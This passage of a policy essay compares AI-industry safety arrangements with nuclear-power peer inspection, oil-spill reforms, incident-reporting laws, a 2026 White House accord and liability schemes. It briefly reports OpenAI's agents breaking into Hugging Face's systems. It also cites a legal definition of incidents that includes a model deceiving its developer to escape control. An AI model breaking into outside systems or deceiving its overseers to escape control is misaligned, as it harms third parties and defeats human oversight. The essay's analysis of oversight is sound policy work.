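The oil spill commission faced the same difficulty, because oil companies compete and use different technologies. It still wanted them to create a safety institute, but it acknowledged that inspections could expose trade secrets and that executives would want assurance against antitrust claims. It also wanted the institute kept apart from the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the industry's safety standards and also lobbied for it, something INPO may not do for nuclear power. People in the industry had told the commission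 that those standards reflected the lowest common denominator. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute anyway.

AI companies could start by sharing warnings that reveal little about their methods. In 2026, a mistake left some of Anthropic's test models connected to the internet. Knowing about it was useful to other companies and revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. However, removing names from reports would protect AI companies less than it protects utilities. A report from one of 66 nuclear sites is fairly anonymous, but only about half a dozen companies build frontier models, so rivals can often guess which one a report came from.

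### What AI companies and governments have built

The shared threat and the competition are features of the industry, so they are much the same for every AI body. The bodies differ mainly in what they can find out and who backs them.

| Arrangement | How others learn from a company's experience | What happens if the company resists |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Inspections by peers, grades and anonymous lessons | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, a report to the NRC |
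| Frontier Model Forum | Joint research and warnings between members | No regulator or insurer is obliged to act |
| Outside evaluators such as METR | Reports on tests and incidents | The company can refuse access |
| Government institutes such as AISI | Tests and published findings | The institute can't order a change |
| Reporting laws in California and the European Union | Reports of serious incidents to a public authority | Fines |
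| White House accord of September 2026 | Audits that go to each company's board | No stated penalty |
| US framework for early access | Government access to a model before release | Participation is voluntary |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which covers roughly what WANO does. The forum resembles INPO more in its membership than in its methods, because its founders did not set it up to send one company's engineers into another or to grade its members.

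Outside evaluators such as METR avoid part of the secrecy problem because they do not sell competing models. They also work with several companies, so they can apply general lessons from one to another. But they rely on companies to grant them access, and they usually lack the day-to-day familiarity with a company's systems that an INPO inspector has with reactors. Government institutes have more standing and can hire their own specialists. One of them, AISI, has found serious problems in frontier models, but in most cases it also depends on the developer's cooperation.

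### Laws that require reports

Reporting laws give a public authority information that a company might prefer to keep private. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Starting in 2027, the law also provides for yearly anonymous summaries of the reports, a little like INPO's practice of removing plant names.

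The definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, theft of a model or loss of control over it that results in injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests and injured nobody, so a company could reasonably doubt that it had to report them. Nuclear owners have to report many equipment failures that hurt no one, and those reports gave analysts precursors to score. A law that covers mainly severe incidents will collect few of the near misses that could provide earlier warning.

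The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that the office can demand the developer's internal records. These powers are closer to the NRC's than to INPO's. The United States had no equivalent federal law, though OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

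### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. It is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the findings of internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some of the companies were already doing some of this.

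Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The steps in the accord don't match that description very well. An auditor reports to the company's own board. The steps leave out the two INPO practices that created peer pressure, which were sending one company's staff to inspect another and showing all the chief executives how each company had done.

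The accord also has little to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of appointing someone to oversee it and a committee of about ten people to monitor the whole effort. On the same day he promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Steinbock's *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) asks who could stop a release if an auditor found a dangerous capability and the company refused to act. The oil spill commission described a precedent from 2004, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, after banks had badly misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally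 flawed".

But INPO was also voluntary, and it took nearly ten years to earn much authority. The accord allows for its steps to become law later. If auditors start work now, a future regulator would at least inherit records and people who know what to look for. The accord's value therefore depends a good deal on how independent the auditors are and whether anyone outside the company sees their findings.

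The early-access framework could, in principle, give the government the kind of knowledge that resident inspectors have. According to Lawfare, an executive order in June 2026 called for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met the major companies in August and produced a voluntary framework, but kept its contents private, which displeased smaller AI companies. INPO also keeps its grades private, but all its members know what its inspectors expect. Small AI developers aren't allowed to read the framework, so they can't prepare to meet its standards.

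### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult contact with outside evaluators can become. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports very different accounts from the two sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but did not give details. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job.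 Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's handling of the matter has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

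The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company had the same legitimate interest as any business in controlling what information it released, but if the researchers are correct, staff who help an outside investigation risk their jobs. Even under OpenAI's account, employees at other companies may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions because they can't tell which disclosure broke the rules.

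INPO reduces this problem by agreeing in advance who may see what. Its inspectors may examine all of a plant's operations, and rules limit where their findings go. An AI evaluator could work under a similar written agreement listing the records it may see, naming the staff who may speak to it freely, and specifying who decides when the company objects. The agreement would need to protect employees who follow it. Disputes would still arise, but the company would find it harder to punish someone for answering a question it had agreed to allow.

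### Liability and insurance

Courts can put pressure on AI companies even where no regulator does. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts decide whether a company was negligent partly by asking what reasonable care required. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. US government guidance recommends that AI companies have a plan to halt a dangerous project, and by the same reasoning, a company without one could be negligent even if its competitors lack one too. The White House accord might have a similar effect, because an injured person's lawyer would have a useful argument if a company had promised an independent audit and never arranged one.

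This pressure is weaker when nobody can prove what caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues point to medicine, where it can be hard to establish whether a faulty AI system or a mistake by the doctor supervising it injured a patient. They therefore recommend that developers document their tests, risks and decisions throughout development. Good records would help careful companies defend themselves and help courts identify careless ones. They also warn against paperwork for its own sake. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear industry complied with formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts.

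The Price-Anderson Act gives US reactor owners a more direct reason than reputation to care about the safety of each other's plants. It caps what the industry must pay after an accident, but if the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant where the accident happened, every US reactor owner has to contribute, in recent years up to about $160 million per reactor. Across about 94 reactors, that comes to about $15 billion.

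Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices and that liability caps could encourage companies to take part. Unlike a cap alone, a shared fund would give each company a reason to want the others inspected. If six frontier developers had to provide $15 billion between them, each would owe $2.5 billion after a rival's disaster. By the earlier formula, a warning that cut the rival's risk by one percentage point would be worth another $25 million to the company that gave it. That would not persuade a company to give up a secret worth $300 million, but it could be enough to make companies share routine warnings.

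A liability cap leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any damage above it, and a company that will never have to pay for the worst outcomes has less reason to prevent them. Insurers would also struggle to set fair premiums for AI. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited can rely on grades from INPO, which inspects every plant. AI insurers have few serious losses to learn from and no comparable inspections, so they might charge careful and careless developers nearly the same.
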